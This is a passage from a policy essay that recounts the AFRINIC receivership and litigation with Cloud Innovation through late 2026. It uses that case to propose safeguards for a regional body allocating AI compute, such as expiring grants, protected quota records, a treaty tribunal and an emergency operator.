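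ICANN warned that it might review whether AFRINIC still met the conditions for being a registry. In July, ICANN's president, Kurt Erik Lindqvist, suggested an independent election expert and public declarations that officials had no ties to any party in the lawsuits (Lindqvist (2025), *ICANN's Open Letter to the Mauritius Minister of Information Technology*). He also asked whether AFRINIC had backups of its records, a question the receiver had not answered for more than two weeks.

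Cloud Innovation petitioned that month to wind AFRINIC up. The prime minister of Mauritius responded by making AFRINIC a "declared company", a legal status that allows the government to investigate it. Cloud Innovation challenged that in court too. In September AFRINIC's members finally elected a board, with what AFRINIC called unprecedented turnout. Cloud Innovation asked the court to invalidate the result.

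### The position in late 2026

AFRINIC now works again in some respects. It met in Cape Town in November 2026 to discuss six draft policies, and its members agreed to renew their engagement (Tredger 2026, *AFRINIC shapes Africa's connectivity blueprint in Cape Town*). The receiver has been approving new grants of addresses, although Cloud Innovation argues he has no authority to do this. In February the board ratified a policy on transferring addresses, and a company sued over it within weeks.

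The receivership has not ended. The receiver asked the court to release him in October 2025, but Cloud Innovation objected, and he was still in office in November 2026. The dispute over Cloud Innovation's membership of AFRINIC has also returned. On 9 October 2026 the company register again listed Cloud Innovation as a member. Cloud Innovation relies on a court order of 11 June 2025, which the receiver had earlier cited as proof that the mistake was corrected. AFRINIC relies on a ruling eight days later that described Cloud Innovation as "simply a resource member" (Nkosi (2026), *Cloud Innovation and AFRINIC dispute membership entry on Mauritius register*). The receiver demanded the entry's removal on 29 October, and the two sides were still disputing it on 6 December (Williams (2026), *Cloud Innovation says Mauritius register lists it as AFRINIC member*).

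In May 2026 the court let ICANN take part in the winding-up case, a year after refusing it a say in the election, according to AFRINIC (2026). According to a CircleID article that relies on an unnamed judge, the petition is expected to return to court in February 2027.

### Capture or unaccountable power

Much of the writing about this dispute is advocacy. Lindqvist wrote that Cloud Innovation's chief executive funds a media outlet, which he did not name, that published more than 50 articles about AFRINIC in two weeks. BTW Media argues Cloud Innovation's case in its coverage. CircleID publishes opinion pieces by outside contributors, including several by Vitus that criticize Cloud Innovation. AFRINIC is a party to the lawsuits, and its own list describes them from its side.

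AFRINIC's supporters believe that one company is trying to take over a public institution. Lindqvist argued that addresses are not assets of any registry, that granting them by need discourages hoarding, and that some parties might be using the crisis to capture AFRINIC for private gain. CircleID's *China and the Geopolitics of Africa's 6.2 Million IPv4 Addresses* presents the matter as one of African sovereignty, because providers and public services need addresses to connect.

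Lu Heng argues that registries refuse to recognise ownership of addresses and artificially restrict the market. Defenders of his company, Cloud Innovation, add that every internet provider leases addresses. In a 2021 exchange on the NANOG mailing list, a forum for network engineers, one participant wrote that AFRINIC's rules did not require address holders to supply connections as well. Another replied that providers lease addresses to customers they connect, and asked sarcastically whether Cloud Innovation had told AFRINIC that it would have no network. AFRINIC explicitly limits use outside Africa only for addresses from its last stocks, which it began to hand out after Cloud Innovation had received its blocks. That helps the company, but it would still have to show that it used the addresses for the purpose stated in its applications.

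The company's complaint about the registry's power deserves more weight than its claim to own the addresses. A registry writes the contract, decides whether a member has broken it, and can cancel numbers that the member's customers depend on. AFRINIC was asking to be trusted with that decision soon after finding that its own staff had stolen addresses. An academic interviewed by Barhoumi and colleagues said that there were corrupt people inside AFRINIC well before Cloud Innovation got involved. The right remedy would have been an independent tribunal rather than ownership, which would let whoever received the largest free grants keep them regardless of what they had promised.

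Cloud Innovation wants ICANN and the other registries to hand African addresses to RIPE NCC or ARIN, at least for a time. According to BTW Media, the company argues that Africa belonged to those two registries' regions before 2005. The transfer would keep the records running but take away the control that African engineers had spent years trying to win. Some governments prefer another solution. Barhoumi and colleagues describe a project by Smart Africa, an alliance of African governments, to put a council of state regulators over AFRINIC, and report that ICANN signed an agreement to support the alliance. The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller objects that nobody would propose such a council for Europe's registry if it had the same legal trouble.

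### Why Europe's pool ran out quietly

Some members of RIPE NCC also exploited its rules, but the one with the most extra accounts could collect only about 70,000 addresses, while Cloud Innovation received about 90 times as many.

The main difference between RIPE NCC and AFRINIC was the size of their grants. In September 2012, RIPE NCC limited each account to 1,024 addresses. Ten months later AFRINIC, which still had plenty, gave Cloud Innovation its first block under the ordinary needs test. By the time addresses became very expensive, a European applicant could no longer get enough from RIPE NCC to fund years of lawsuits.

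RIPE NCC also had more money and nearly 20,000 members, against just over 2,000 at AFRINIC, so one company's legal campaign would have been much less dangerous to it. But registries in poor regions do not always fall into crisis. Latin America's registry, LACNIC, began rationing its last four million or so addresses in 2014, when addresses sold for about $10 each, and finished its pool in 2020 without losing its board. AFRINIC had the bad luck to hold a large stock while prices rose.

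### Safeguards for a regional compute body

A compute body would face the same price gap on a larger scale. At $1,000 a year per H100-equivalent, Africa's reserve would rent for $400 million a year, more than ten times what Cloud Innovation's whole holding could earn. The body could keep most of that profit in Africa by making small grants, limiting how much each ultimate owner can hold, and leasing any surplus at the market price.

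A body that allocates AI compute between countries should make grants that end after a year unless the holder renews them. AFRINIC had to take addresses away from a holder, and a court could stop it with a single injunction. When a grant expires, the holder has to persuade a judge to extend it, which is usually harder than persuading one to block a revocation. A judge might still extend it for a company that had spent billions on chips.

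Quota records would need more protection than AFRINIC gave its address records. A dishonest employee could add a false quota of 50,000 H100-equivalents, which would be worth $50 million a year. Guilmette estimated that all the stolen addresses he had found were worth about that much in total. Two people in different offices should approve every change, and another region should keep a copy that local staff cannot edit. Auditors could also compare quotas with approved applications every year, a check AFRINIC made only after the theft. For quotas in use, they could check chip makers' sales records as well. Unused quotas would be the easiest to forge because they have no hardware to check.

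The courts are a harder problem. Governments could sign a treaty with the host country that protects the body's bank accounts and register from seizure. This protection alone would make the body as unaccountable as Lu Heng says registries are, so the treaty would also need an independent tribunal that hears appeals from any holder and decides them by a deadline.

The tribunal would have to handle temporary orders differently from how the Mauritian courts did. A provider that wrongly loses its addresses may lose its customers within hours, so letting it keep them during a case is reasonable. But a developer that keeps its chips running during a case may finish training the model before the judge decides. The freeze on AFRINIC's accounts lasted 84 days, and a frontier training run can take about 90. The tribunal should be able to stop the disputed training during the case and award compensation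 later if the body was wrong. Chips used only to serve customers could stay on.

A rich opponent can win by prolonging a case. The new board said in a member update that lawsuits had cost AFRINIC millions of dollars, and according to the CircleID article, a Kenyan association asked for donations to keep the registry running. A regional compute body could put a small part of its leasing income into a legal reserve held in several countries. One per cent of $400 million would be $4 million a year, which might be enough against a company like Cloud Innovation but would not be enough against a developer that spends more than $100 billion a year on data centres. All the regions would have to share the cost of defending any one of them, and the treaty would have to limit the damages that a holder could claim.

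Finally, somebody outside the region must be able to step in quickly. ICANN had recognised AFRINIC, but for three years it could do little more than write letters, offer help and make a court application that failed. If sales of computing power keep growing at the present rate, a compute body that stopped working for three years would return to a market with quarterly sales 16 times as large.

The founding treaty could name an emergency operator in another region to take over the register if the body's board could not meet for, say, 60 days, or if a court froze its accounts. The registries' draft rules would allow something similar for 90 days at a time. With compute, governments would have a reason to seek control of the emergency operator. One that wanted Africa's reserve could provoke a crisis and then offer to manage it. The treaty should therefore let the operator renew existing grants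 and keep the records, but not move any quota out of the region before a new board takes office.
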